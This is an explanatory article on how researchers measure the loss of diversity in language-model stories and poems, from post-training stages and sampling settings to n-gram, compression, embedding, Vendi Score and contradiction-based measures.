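# How loss of diversity in AI-written stories and poems is measured

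## What does it mean for a model's creative writing to lose diversity?

The diversity of a set of stories or poems is how much they differ from one another in their words, their meaning or the events they recount. Researchers speak of a loss of diversity (or "mode collapse") when a language model's texts resemble one another more closely than the texts in some comparison set do. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts research on varied output by the purpose the output serves. Under this scheme, sameness counts as a failure in creative writing but is what we want when people ask a factual question, such as what the capital of France is.

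For example, Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, sent OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini the request "Write a 1500 word potential American story" fifty times. In most of the fifty stories, a woman returns to her small home town after some stressful years in a big city. An old friend or neighbour tells her about a problem, such as a drought or a developer who wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. The exceptions are minor, such as a protagonist who is a grandmother or one who reopens a train station instead of holding a festival. Names and other details also recur in model stories. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found an Elias in about a quarter of 20,000 stories from four newer models, and a lighthouse in half of them.

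Now suppose that fifty people had each sent the request about an American story once. Each would have received a competent story and had no reason to complain. Rettberg and Wigers point out that any one of these stories seems to be about a particular person in a particular situation, and that this impression disappears only when someone reads them together. Even a careful critic would not find the defect by studying one story about a woman who goes home, because the defect is how similar the stories are to each other.

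Diversity is a property of a set of texts, so researchers have to measure it across the set, for example by comparing every pair. Fifty stories make 1,225 pairs. Ordinary quality checks don't detect a loss of diversity, because a reader who marks stories one at a time would give excellent marks to all fifty copies of the best story.

### From base model to finished story

Several stages of training, and then a few settings at the moment of writing, all affect how varied the stories come out.

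A *base model* is trained only to predict text, using a very large collection of documents. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the main part of this collection contained 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Given a request for a story, a base model continues the text, which may produce a story or just more requests.

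*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. These examples may come from people or from other models, and their range matters. SFT for one branch of Olmo 3 used answers from just two other models.

*Preference tuning* trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The most common method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, using the model from before preference tuning as its reference point.

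In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes new answers, a judge scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The judge may be a human rater, a reward model (a separate model trained to predict human preferences) or a language model given scoring instructions. It normally scores one text at a time, so a story gets no credit for differing from the model's other stories.

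Sampling settings also affect diversity. At every step, the trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. To apply a *temperature* *T*, the software first raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one, so a temperature below 1 favours the likely tokens even more. With *top-p*, the software draws only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

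Sampling settings can reduce diversity without any change to the model's training. Suppose a model is about to name its hero and gives Elias a probability of 60%, Mara 30% and Tom 10%, with each name a single token. A temperature of 0.6 changes these to roughly 73%, 23% and 4%. A top-p of 0.95 then removes Tom, because Elias and Mara together already cover 96%. Without these settings, about one story in ten would have had a hero named Tom.

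Karouzos and colleagues used those settings for every version of Olmo 3 they tested. Using the same settings makes the comparison between versions fair, but the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0, so its output was probably less varied than it would have been at that temperature.

*Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) shows why researchers restrict which words a model can sample. Completely random sampling from these much earlier models let in very unlikely words, and the text deteriorated after them because the models had not been trained on such mistakes. Beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall, tended to give short, generic sentences. The researchers chose to sample from the ten most likely words, with a temperature tuned for each model. Some variety is only noise, and researchers can always get more of it by making the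 writing worse.

### Which texts to compare

"These stories are too similar" can mean at least four things, depending on which texts go into the comparison.

*Per-prompt diversity* is how much one model's outputs for the same prompt differ from each other. The fifty American stories are one such set of outputs. This comparison most directly shows whether different users would receive similar work, because fifty samples for one prompt represent fifty people typing the same request into the same product.

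*Cross-prompt diversity* is the difference among outputs for different prompts. When it is low, even people who ask for different things receive similar work. Rettberg and Wigers's stories can also be compared this way, because they asked for fifty for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all. The setting changes with the country, but the plot mostly stays the same. In the Norwegian stories, a local girl wanders into the forest, meets spirits who warn her of some threat to the village, and usually rallies the community. In one story for Ghana, the young people have lost interest in tradition, so the protagonist organises a festival and teaches them the old dances.

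Researchers also calculate per-prompt and cross-prompt diversity differently. Let *D* be any score for how varied a set of texts is. For per-prompt diversity, a researcher computes *D* on several outputs for each prompt and averages the results over the prompts. For cross-prompt diversity, the researcher takes one output from each prompt and computes *D* on that mixed set. A model that always wrote the same story for a given prompt would have no per-prompt diversity, but it could still have high cross-prompt diversity if its stories varied from prompt to prompt.

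Comparing the outputs of *different models* matters because people can choose between products. If the stories from two companies' models converge, switching from one to the other won't give a user more variety. Dhingra distinguishes convergence within one model from convergence between models. This distinction is useful because two models might each produce repetitive stories that have nothing in common with the other's.

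Finally, researchers compare model outputs with *human texts*. Human responses to the same prompt also overlap to some degree, and the overlap among model stories is hard to interpret without knowing how large that human overlap is.

### A loss compared with what?

A loss of diversity means that a model's writing is less varied than it was before, or than writing from another source. Researchers use two baselines, the base model and human writers, for different purposes.

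Researchers compare the finished assistant with its base model to find out how post-training changed its diversity. Both models share the same initial training, so if the sampling settings also match, any difference in diversity must come from post-training. Researchers need a comparison with human texts to find out whether readers are getting a narrower range of stories than people would have written. The two comparisons can give different results. An assistant could be less varied than its base model but still as varied as a group of human writers, or the base model could already be less varied than the humans.

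Base models ramble or ignore the request, and this can inflate their diversity scores, because a text that wanders off topic differs from the others in its set. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared ten models with human writers but left out the Olmo 3 base model, because in early trials its stories were incoherent and it kept overrunning the word limit. Karouzos and colleagues kept the base model in their comparison. When they had a language model compare stories in pairs, it chose those of the fully trained assistants over those of the base model more than 97% of the time. They acknowledge that this judge has weaknesses, but the margin suggests that some of the variety post-training removes was not worth having. On mathematics and coding tasks, they could estimate how much by recomputing diversity among the correct answers alone,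 but they could not do this for stories, which have no answer key.

Most studies take their human-written stories from WritingPrompts. Fan and colleagues built this collection from three years of posts on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where users post a premise and other users reply with stories. It holds 303,358 stories with an average length of about 734 words. Under the forum's rules, a story must have at least 30 words, avoid profanity and take inspiration from the prompt, though it needn't meet every requirement in it. The collection is useful for research on diversity because several people have answered the same prompt, much as several samples from a model would.

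The match is rough, though. The writers' skill and the length of their stories vary a great deal, and Fan and colleagues note many misspellings, which would raise a simple count of different words, falsely suggesting more variety. There are also few stories for each prompt. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024), which pairs the collection with stories from a GPT model, reports an average of 2.8 in the training portion, while Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt from each model. The human writers also aren't independent of one another the way samples from a model are, because someone who has read the earlier replies may deliberately write something different.

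Thennal D K and Hatzel dealt with several of these problems by filtering. They kept only stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes, and only pairs posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that the later writer had little chance to react to the earlier story. After some cleaning by hand, they had 44 prompts, each with two pairs of human stories. The comparison is much cleaner, but it is small and covers only very short stories that were popular on one forum. Upvotes may well favour certain kinds of story, in which case the filter makes human stories look less varied than they are on the forum as a whole.

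Fifty human stories usually come from fifty people, while fifty model stories come from a single model. This would be unfair as a contest between authors, since one person who answered the same prompt fifty times would presumably repeat a good deal too. But it's the right comparison for the effect on readers and users, because one model takes the place of many writers when many people use it. The choice of human writing also matters. Rettberg and Wigers concede that Hallmark films, a corporate product, were already very alike before anyone used AI to write them.

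### Looking at one stage at a time

Comparing a finished assistant with its base model shows that post-training as a whole changed something. To find out which stage caused the change, a researcher needs a copy of the model from after each stage, and companies that offer only the finished assistant don't release these copies.

Researchers can get around this by running the training stages themselves. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* did so with a series of models trained in a controlled setup, and found that SFT and the later reward-based stage affect diversity differently, depending on whether you measure the spread of next-token predictions or the finished outputs. Researchers can also use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, when a developer releases them. The developer of Olmo 3 released checkpoints of the base model and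 of the versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, so Karouzos and colleagues could give the same prompts to 13 checkpoints of the same size and see how the scores changed from one stage to the next.

Even so, the effects of the training stages can't be separated perfectly. The Olmo 3 branch that answers directly began its SFT from a model that had already been through SFT on the reasoning branch, so its "SFT" score reflects two rounds of SFT. Karouzos and colleagues describe the reinforcement learning as using verifiable rewards, such as whether an answer is correct, so a change in the stories at that stage need not come from a judge scoring the prose.

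In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and measured per-prompt and cross-prompt diversity separately (they say "per-input" and "across-input"). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model using scores from a reward model that has learned from human preferences. The paper compares three ways of producing a summary: the SFT model alone, the model after RLHF, and "best of 16", which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

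Per-prompt diversity was much lower after RLHF than after SFT, both in word sequences and in meaning. Cross-prompt diversity also fell, but far less. Best of 16 had about the same cross-prompt diversity as SFT or more, so using the reward model to pick answers can't alone explain that drop. A third measure, which checks whether outputs contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference in either kind of diversity. Strengthening the penalty that RLHF imposes on a model for drifting away from its SFT version lowered per-prompt diversity, although one would expect it to protect diversity.

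Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice for story generation, but they didn't test stories, so it's unclear how far their findings carry over to fiction. Good stories from one prompt needn't resemble one another the way good summaries of one post should. Their comparison also starts from the SFT model, so it can't show how much diversity SFT had already removed from the base model. When they applied the same measures to instruction following, a more general task, they found no meaningful differences. They suspected that the measures were at fault, since these suit outputs of about a sentence. They also warned that models tend to write longer outputs after RLHF, and that most diversity scores don't correct for length. Both problems apply to stories, which run to hundreds of words.

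## What do word-based measures count, and what do they miss?

Word-based measures estimate the diversity of a set of texts from how often the same words and phrases recur in it. Most start from *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* neighbouring words. "The old lighthouse" contains three 1-grams (the single words), two 2-grams ("the old" and "old lighthouse") and one 3-gram. A computer can count n-grams exactly without judging what a story means, but these measures count two phrasings of the same idea as different, just as they would two different ideas.

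### Three common scores

The simplest score is *distinct-n*. A researcher pools all the texts in a set, counts the different n-grams (*N*) and divides by the total number of n-grams (*C*):

distinct-*n* = *N* / *C*

A higher value means more diversity, and a set in which no n-gram repeats scores 1. Some papers call the same ratio unique-n or, for single words, the type-token ratio.

*Self-BLEU* compares texts in pairs. BLEU comes from machine translation, where it measures how many of a translation's n-grams also occur in a reference translation. It usually combines the results for n-grams of one to four words. To measure diversity, researchers use the texts in the set as references for each other:

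self-BLEU = the average of BLEU(*a*, *b*) over all pairs of different texts *a* and *b*

A high Self-BLEU score means less diversity. BLEU multiplies its component scores together, so two texts with no four-word phrase in common score 0 unless the software adjusts for this. Self-BLEU is also slow because it compares texts in pairs, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of texts. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* that pairwise scores of this kind would take between 48 and 800 hours to compute for about 50,000 instructions.

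The *compression ratio* is much faster. A program such as gzip shrinks a file by replacing each repeated string with a pointer to an earlier copy. The researcher joins all the texts into one file and compresses it:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

Repetitive text shrinks more, so a high value means less diversity. It's worth checking which size a paper divides by which. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues describe the ratio in words as compressed size over original size, but their formula and their scores, which are all above 2, use original size over compressed size. Gzip looks for repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly eight stories of the usual WritingPrompts length, so the order of the stories in the file can affect the result.

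### Why a paraphrase counts as a new story

Take three invented story openings of eight words each:

- A: The widow came home and saved the farm.
- B: A bereaved wife returned, rescuing her family's land.
- C: The robot came home and ate the cat.

A and B tell the same story, and C tells a different one. The three openings contain 24 words, of which 18 are different, so distinct-1 is 18/24 = 0.75. Each opening has seven 2-grams, for a total of 21. "Came home" and "home and" each occur twice, so there are 19 different 2-grams and distinct-2 is 19/21 = 0.90.

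Those scores describe the whole set. The table gives the scores for each pair of openings, along with their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both openings divided by the number that appear in either.

| Pair | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (same story) | 15/16 = 0.94 | 14/14 = 1.00 | 0/15 = 0 |
| A and C (different stories) | 10/16 = 0.63 | 12/14 = 0.86 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
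| B and C (different stories) | 15/16 = 0.94 | 14/14 = 1.00 | 0/15 = 0 |

The two paraphrases get the same scores as B and C, which are unrelated. The widow and the robot score as the similar pair because both texts contain the words "came home".

Real stories are longer and share more words, so the scores would be less extreme, but the problem remains. If a model told Rettberg and Wigers's homecoming plot fifty times in different words each time, distinct-n and self-BLEU would both rate the set as varied.

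### Longer texts look less diverse

Distinct-n falls as texts get longer, even if the writer's habits stay the same, because words like "the" and "and" keep recurring but count as new only once. Psychologists had this problem in the 1940s when they used the ratio of different words to total words to study children's speech, as Liu, Sabour and colleagues recount in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022). The more a child said, the lower the score. Liu and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial text by drawing words from one fixed distribution, so that only the length varied. Distinct-1 still dropped sharply.

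Shaib, Barrow and colleagues found the same effect in news writing. They scored 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles, averaging 452 words, and their human-written summaries, averaging 52. The compression ratio was 2.62 for the articles and 2.28 for the summaries, which would suggest that people repeat themselves more in longer texts. Scores based on counts of different words were closely related to length, while self-BLEU was only weakly related to it.

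They also scored summaries by six language models. StableLM had the highest compression ratio, but it also wrote the longest summaries. When the researchers cut every text to the length of the shortest one for the same article, Llama-2 had the highest ratio, at 2.96, and StableLM's was 2.39. All six models still had higher ratios than the human texts, though for three of them the difference was very small. Length had distorted the ranking of the models, but it didn't account for the whole difference between models and people.

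Cutting texts to equal length may mean recomputing every score when another model is added to the comparison. It also leaves out the later parts of long texts, including the endings of stories.

The length effect can also distort training. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) reports that common diversity metrics, and even the reward models used in preference tuning, systematically score shorter outputs higher. A developer who picks training stories by their diversity score may therefore be picking short ones.

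### Correcting for length

Liu and colleagues proposed *expectation-adjusted distinct* (EAD) to remove the length effect. It keeps the count of different words, *N*, but divides it by the number of different words expected in that much text.

To calculate the expected number, they imagine drawing *C* words at random from a vocabulary of *V* words, all equally likely. The chance that one draw misses a particular word is (*V* − 1)/*V*, and the chance that all *C* draws miss it is that fraction raised to the power *C*. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that the word appears at least once. Adding up that chance over all *V* words gives the expected count, so:

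EAD = *N* / (*V* × [1 − ((*V* − 1)/*V*)^*C*])

A high value means more diversity, as with distinct-n.

Real writers don't draw words evenly. Liu and colleagues chose the even draw because the true expected count is too hard to calculate, and they assume that the two counts are roughly proportional. How well EAD corrects for length depends on the amount of text. With *V* set to 30,522, a vocabulary size they recommend, the expected count for the 24 words of the three openings is 23.99, so EAD is 0.75, the same as distinct-1. For 8,000 words, or sixteen stories of 500 words, the expected count is about 7,040, still close to the total. The correction becomes large only with much more text, such as 80,000 words, where the expected count is about 28,300. EAD probably removes only part of the length effect in a typical set of outputs for one prompt.

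Liu and colleagues found that EAD stayed fairly level in tests on sets of 2,000 sentences, but it still fell with length on Twitter data. They suspect that Twitter's length limit makes people pack more into short posts, and they advise checking how EAD behaves on a dataset before relying on the measure.

They also compared EAD with the ratings of crowd workers, who judged sets of chat replies from ten systems. EAD agreed with the workers slightly better than distinct-1 did, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.67 on one dataset and 0.60 against 0.56 on the other. But they told workers not to just count different words, because it is harder to add new ones to a longer sentence. The workers were therefore supposed to correct for length, as EAD does, which gives EAD an advantage. The replies also averaged only about eight to eleven words, so the test is weak evidence about stories.

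EAD is also difficult to apply to longer phrases. Karouzos and colleagues average it over n-grams of one to five tokens but keep *V* at the size of the model's vocabulary, even though there are far more possible five-token sequences than single tokens. This makes the expected count too low for longer sequences, and the ratio can rise above 1, so they have to cap the final score.

### Noise and loops

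Rare and garbled words raise word-based scores, as the misspellings in WritingPrompts do. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2025) reports an extreme case, measured in stories that OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, produced at many points during its initial training. The score for word variety was exceptionally high before training began, when the model produced random tokens. It fell sharply by the first checkpoint and then slowly rose as the model learned. A high score can therefore come from a rich vocabulary or from gibberish, and someone has to read the texts to tell which.

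Loops have the opposite effect. A model sometimes gets stuck repeating the same sentence, and such a text lowers the whole set's score even if it resembles none of the other texts.

Distinct-n pools all the texts, so it mixes repetition *within* a text with repetition *between* texts. Suppose one model writes "Snow fell, snow fell" and "Dogs barked, dogs barked", while another writes "Snow fell, dogs barked" twice. Each model has used four different words out of eight, so distinct-1 is 0.5 for both, even though the first model's texts share no words and the second model's are identical.

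If post-training stops a model from looping but also makes its stories more alike, a pooled score can rise while the diversity that matters to users falls. This may partly explain a result from Karouzos and colleagues, who pool 16 outputs per prompt. In one branch of Olmo 3, EAD on stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the stories became more similar in meaning.

Pairwise scores such as self-BLEU avoid this confusion because they only compare one text with another. *Self-repetition*, which Shaib, Barrow and colleagues include in their comparison, also avoids it. The researcher counts how many other texts contain each 4-gram in a text, adds up the counts, and takes the logarithm of the total plus one. The score for the set is the average over its texts, and a high score means less diversity. Length still affects the score because a longer text has more 4-grams that could appear in other texts.

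### Repeated grammar

Sentences can follow the same pattern without sharing any words. Researchers find such patterns by using software to label each word with its part of speech and then looking for repeated sequences of labels. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) defines a *template* as a sequence of labels that occurs at least a chosen number of times in a set of texts, and looks for templates of four to eight labels.

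Guo and colleagues found that some sequences of parts of speech are frequent in model stories and less common in human ones. One example is "its feathers stained with blood", which is a pronoun, a noun, a verb, a preposition and another noun. "His coat covered in dust" follows the same pattern. Guo and colleagues also found the pattern of "the old woman down the street" in human stories but not in the models' stories.

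Templates also miss paraphrases. The widow and robot openings match label for label, while the bereaved wife's has a different structure, so a search for templates would again pair the wrong stories. But templates can show a sameness of style that word counts miss. Researchers can also compress the labels instead of the words. On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the resulting score showed more differences between human and model text than any other score Shaib, Barrow and colleagues tried.

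### How model stories compare with human ones

Guo and colleagues compared human stories from WritingPrompts with stories by six open models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model wrote one story for each of 10,000 prompts, so the results concern diversity across prompts.

Their lexical score is the average of distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3. To limit the effect of length, they calculated each from a random sample of 40,000 n-grams. For the syntactic score, they turned each sentence into a tree showing which words depend on which, and averaged the distance between pairs of trees. They also estimated what share of the human stories' sentence structures fell within each model's range. In all three columns of the table, a higher number means more diversity.

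| Source of stories | Lexical score | Syntactic score | Human structures covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 59.0 | 65.4 | – |
| Mistral-NeMo | 56.9 | 58.1 | 65.9% |
| Gemma-2 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 56.0 | 55.5 | 75.3% |
| Falcon | 52.9 | 52.6 | 75.0% |
| OLMo | 52.5 | 53.8 | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1 | 52.3 | 55.6 | 35.2% |

In stories, where writers have more freedom, every model scored below the human writers on both words and grammar. But when summarising news articles, all six models produced summaries with higher lexical scores than the human ones, so the shortfall in stories isn't simply due to small vocabularies.

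Some of the lexical gap may come from the set-up. Misspellings raise the human score. The models wrote at a temperature of 0.6, and their lexical scores went up when Guo and colleagues raised it. The syntactic scores didn't rise in the same way, and for OLMo and Falcon they fell, so sampling settings are less likely to explain the gap in grammar. Asking the models to be "as creative as possible" made very little difference to any score.

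The two measures of grammar rank the models' variety differently. Falcon has the lowest syntactic score but covers three quarters of the sentence structures found in human writing, while Gemma-2 has the second-highest score among the models but covers only 38%. The syntactic score depends on how much a typical pair of sentences differs, whereas coverage depends on the full range of structures a model uses. A model could use most human structures occasionally and still write most of its sentences in much the same way.

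In Guo and colleagues' results, Gemma-2 has higher lexical and syntactic diversity scores than Qwen2.5, and Llama-3.1 has a slightly higher syntactic score than Qwen2.5. Yet they describe Qwen2.5 as more diverse in every respect than Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and OLMo, and use it to suggest that filtering training data less strictly makes stories more diverse.

They also compared the six models with their base versions. Post-training raised lexical diversity and lowered syntactic diversity. In OLMo, the one model they followed stage by stage, SFT changed little, and both shifts appeared after DPO. Anyone who measured only words would have concluded that post-training made these stories more varied.

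### Finding recycled names and phrases

Word-based measures are most reliable when a model reuses exact wording. Hamilton and Mimno, for example, looked at how often a hero is called Elias, which only requires counting the stories that contain the name. A researcher can also take the first five words of every story and list the most common openings. These counts take little computation, even for many thousands of stories, and anyone who doubts a result can check it against the stories.

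Shaib, Barrow and colleagues released free software that finds exact matches of two to ten words and shows which texts contain them. For an overall picture, they recommend reporting the compression ratio for words and for parts of speech, self-repetition and self-BLEU, always with the texts' average length. Most other n-gram scores add little, because they rise and fall with the compression ratio.

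These scores can agree well when the texts are of similar length. One test used pieces that people had written alone, with GPT-3, or with a later version of the model tuned to follow instructions. The pieces in each group averaged between 370 and 375 words. The compression ratio was 2.90 for people writing alone, 2.94 with GPT-3 and 3.06 with the tuned model, and the other four reported scores put the groups in the same order.

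## What do measures based on meaning capture in a story?

Word-based measures treat a paraphrase as a new story. To avoid this, researchers use language models to estimate how close texts are in meaning. They may convert each text into numbers and compare the numbers, run a classifier on each pair of texts, or test how well some of the texts help a model predict the others.

### From a text to an embedding

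An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text. A *sentence encoder* is a model trained to produce similar embeddings for texts with similar meanings. Karouzos and colleagues used a freely available encoder, Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, for their stories. It splits a text into word pieces and computes a list of 768 numbers for each piece, based on the piece and the words around it. It then averages these lists into a single list and scales that list, as a vector, to a length of one.

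The developers trained the encoder on about 1.17 billion pairs of related texts. The encoder was given one text from a pair and had to pick out the other from a set of randomly chosen texts. Most of the pairs came from Reddit comments. Others matched a question with its answer or a scientific paper's title with its abstract, but none of the datasets matched stories by plot. Because a question doesn't mean the same as its answer, this training rewards matching texts by topic as well as by meaning.

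### Average distance and the Vendi Score

To compare two embeddings, researchers usually compute their *cosine similarity*. For lists scaled to a length of one, this means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the products. The result is 1 for identical embeddings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, and the score for a set is the average over its pairs:

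mean distance = the average of 1 − cos(*a*, *b*) over all pairs of different texts *a* and *b*

A higher mean distance between stories indicates more diversity. If two of three stories are identical and the third is unrelated to them, the pairwise distances are 0, 1 and 1, and the mean is 0.67.

The *Vendi Score*, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, expresses diversity as an effective number of different items. The calculation starts from a table of the similarities between all the texts, including each text's similarity to itself. For the same three stories, it is:

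| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Story 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Story 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The researcher divides every entry by the number of texts, here three, and computes the *eigenvalues* of the resulting matrix. These are numbers that add up to 1 and show how much of the set lies along each independent direction of variation. Here they are 2/3 for the two identical stories, 1/3 for the unrelated one, and 0, because the second copy adds nothing new. The score is the exponential of their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread:

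Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where λ stands for each eigenvalue in turn and 0 ln 0 counts as 0

For the three stories this gives exp(0.637), or about 1.89. The set contains two different stories, but the score is a little below 2 because one appears twice and the other once. A set of identical texts scores 1, and a set of *n* completely dissimilar texts scores *n*.

Mean distance and the Vendi Score behave differently as variety increases. Suppose a large set of stories is split evenly among unrelated plots. With two, four and eight plots, the mean distance is about 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so each doubling raises it by less. The Vendi Score is 2, 4 and 8, the same as the number of plots.

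The Vendi Score also rises when features vary independently. In a set of stories, half might take place at sea and half in a city, and half might end happily and half sadly. Two stories have a similarity of 1 if they share both features, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. If every sea story ends happily and every city story sadly, the Vendi Score is 2. If all four combinations are equally common, it is 2.83. The mean distance between stories is about 0.5 in both cases.

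*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores that differ in their sensitivity to common and rare items. It recommends versions near the end more sensitive to rare items for measuring diversity, and the opposite end for detecting duplicates. The version most sensitive to duplicates is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, which gives the three stories a score of 1.5.

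With real embeddings, an effective number such as the Vendi Score is easy to misread. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 stories per prompt and found that the mean distance fell from 0.54 for the Olmo 3 base model to about 0.20 for the finished assistants, while the Vendi Score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A score of 2.6 could come from a few clusters of near-copies or from 16 different stories that all resemble one another to the same degree. If every pair of 16 different stories had a similarity of 0.80, the score would be about 2.7, so a score of 2.6 doesn't show that the assistants had only two or three plots.

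### What else changes the distance

A shared prompt makes all the stories in a set more similar. If sixteen people write about a lighthouse keeper, every story will probably mention the sea, the lamp and solitude. If these shared details gave every pair of stories a similarity of 0.5, the Vendi Score would be about 7 instead of 16, even if the plots had nothing in common. This matters little when comparing two models on the same prompts, but it makes scores from different prompts hard to compare.

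When stories come from different prompts, differences in topic can hide a repeated plot. Rettberg and Wigers's stories for Norway and Ghana differ in setting, names and customs, so an encoder may well place them far apart even when both are about a young person who saves a community's traditions.

By default, all-mpnet-base-v2 also discards everything after the first 384 word pieces, or roughly 300 English words. One of its settings files gives a limit of 512, but a maintainer confirmed in paulmoonraker's forum thread, *max model size / max seq length*, that the lower limit applies. The average WritingPrompts story is more than twice as long, so the encoder would ignore over half of it, including the ending. Unless Karouzos and colleagues changed the default, their scores for long stories describe only the openings. Even 384 word pieces is more than the encoder was trained on, since Sentence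 Transformers used sequences of at most 128 and intends it for sentences and short paragraphs.

The choice of model matters as well. Tevet and Berant (2021) published a benchmark for testing diversity measures on sets of texts written by people. For the story task, crowd workers wrote five different endings to a short story, then chose one of their endings and paraphrased it five times. A good measure should give the five different endings a higher score than the five paraphrases. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports how often various measures can distinguish the two kinds of set using the best single cutoff.

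On a difficult part of the benchmark, chosen so that distinct-n does no better than chance, an encoder called SentBERT sorted 80% of the story sets correctly. BERT-STS, another sentence-similarity model, sorted only 64% correctly. Embeddings can therefore solve much of the paraphrase problem, at least for endings of about a sentence, but the measure may be much weaker with a different similarity model.

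A single distance between two stories also combines differences in topic, tone, style and plot. Two stories may be far apart because only one is a comedy or because their endings differ, and the distance could be the same in either case. Researchers can separate some of these aspects by embedding descriptions of plot components or by using encoders trained to respond to style.

Rambling or off-topic outputs also inflate embedding distances, so a base model's high scores need the same caution here. Friedman and Dieng advise reporting the Vendi Score together with a measure of quality.

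### Checking whether texts contradict each other

*Natural-language inference* is the task of deciding whether, if one sentence is true, a second must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction), or could be either (neutral). *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) uses these labels to score the diversity of a set of chat replies. A classifier labels every pair of replies in both directions, so three replies produce six labels. Each contradiction adds 1 to the score, each entailment subtracts 1, and each neutral label counts as 0. In one of the paper's examples, two contradictions, three neutral labels and one entailment give a score of 1. Another version multiplies each contradiction or entailment by the classifier's confidence in that label.

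Across 200 sets of human-written replies from Tevet and Berant's benchmark, the score had a correlation of 0.63 with people's ratings of diversity, or 0.64 with the confidence weights. Counting entailments alone did as well (−0.65), while counting contradictions alone reached only 0.46. Most of the score's success may therefore come from detecting replies that repeat each other. The score was about as good as SentBERT at separating high-diversity sets from low-diversity ones.

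Contradiction is harder to interpret in fiction. If a classifier labels the openings about the widow and the bereaved wife as entailing each other, those two ordered pairs contribute −2. The robot opening forms four more ordered pairs with the other two. If the classifier treats the openings as separate events, the four pairs are neutral and the total is −2. If it treats them as competing accounts of who came home, the four pairs are contradictions and the total is +2.

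This makes one of Karouzos and colleagues' results hard to interpret. A score above 1 on their scale means that contradictions outnumber entailments. On WritingPrompts, Olmo 3's reasoning branch ended at 1.12 and the branch that answers directly ended at 1.02, even though both had lost most of their embedding diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the models still write logically distinct narratives. But two versions of the same plot will contradict each other if the keeper is named Elias in one and Mara in the other, or if the storm comes in spring in one and autumn in the other. The scores therefore show that details differ, but they are weak evidence that the plots differ.

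### Grouping outputs that readers would treat as the same

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) calls two outputs *functionally equivalent* if someone who has seen one would be unlikely to benefit from seeing the other. Under this definition, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same story. The definition fits the concern about repetitive fiction better than a distance measure does, but someone has to decide which differences a reader would value.

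The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand, then trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and kept 100 for testing. To score a model, they draw ten outputs for a prompt and sort them into groups one at a time. The classifier compares each new output with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. The output joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The diversity score, distinct_*k*, is the number of groups among *k* outputs, so with ten outputs it runs from 1 to 10. It is unrelated to distinct-n, which is based on n-gram counts.

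A second score includes quality. It assumes that a user who has seen one output asks for another with probability *p*, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.8:

utility = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*^*k*) × Σ *p*^(*i* − 1) × *u*_*i*

Here *u*_*i* is the quality of output *i*, on a scale of 1 to 10 derived from a reward model, but an output that repeats an earlier one gets 0. If a model wrote the same story ten times and the story scored 8, the model's utility would be about 1.8.

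Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,100 prompts. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 groups in ten outputs, Gemini 2.0 Pro 2.25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 2 fell from 5.66 groups with 2 billion parameters to 3.03 with 27 billion, and its utility fell from 4.63 to 3.77. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters was the most varied model, at 6.74 groups, but its utility was only 2.81, so many of its different outputs were presumably poor.

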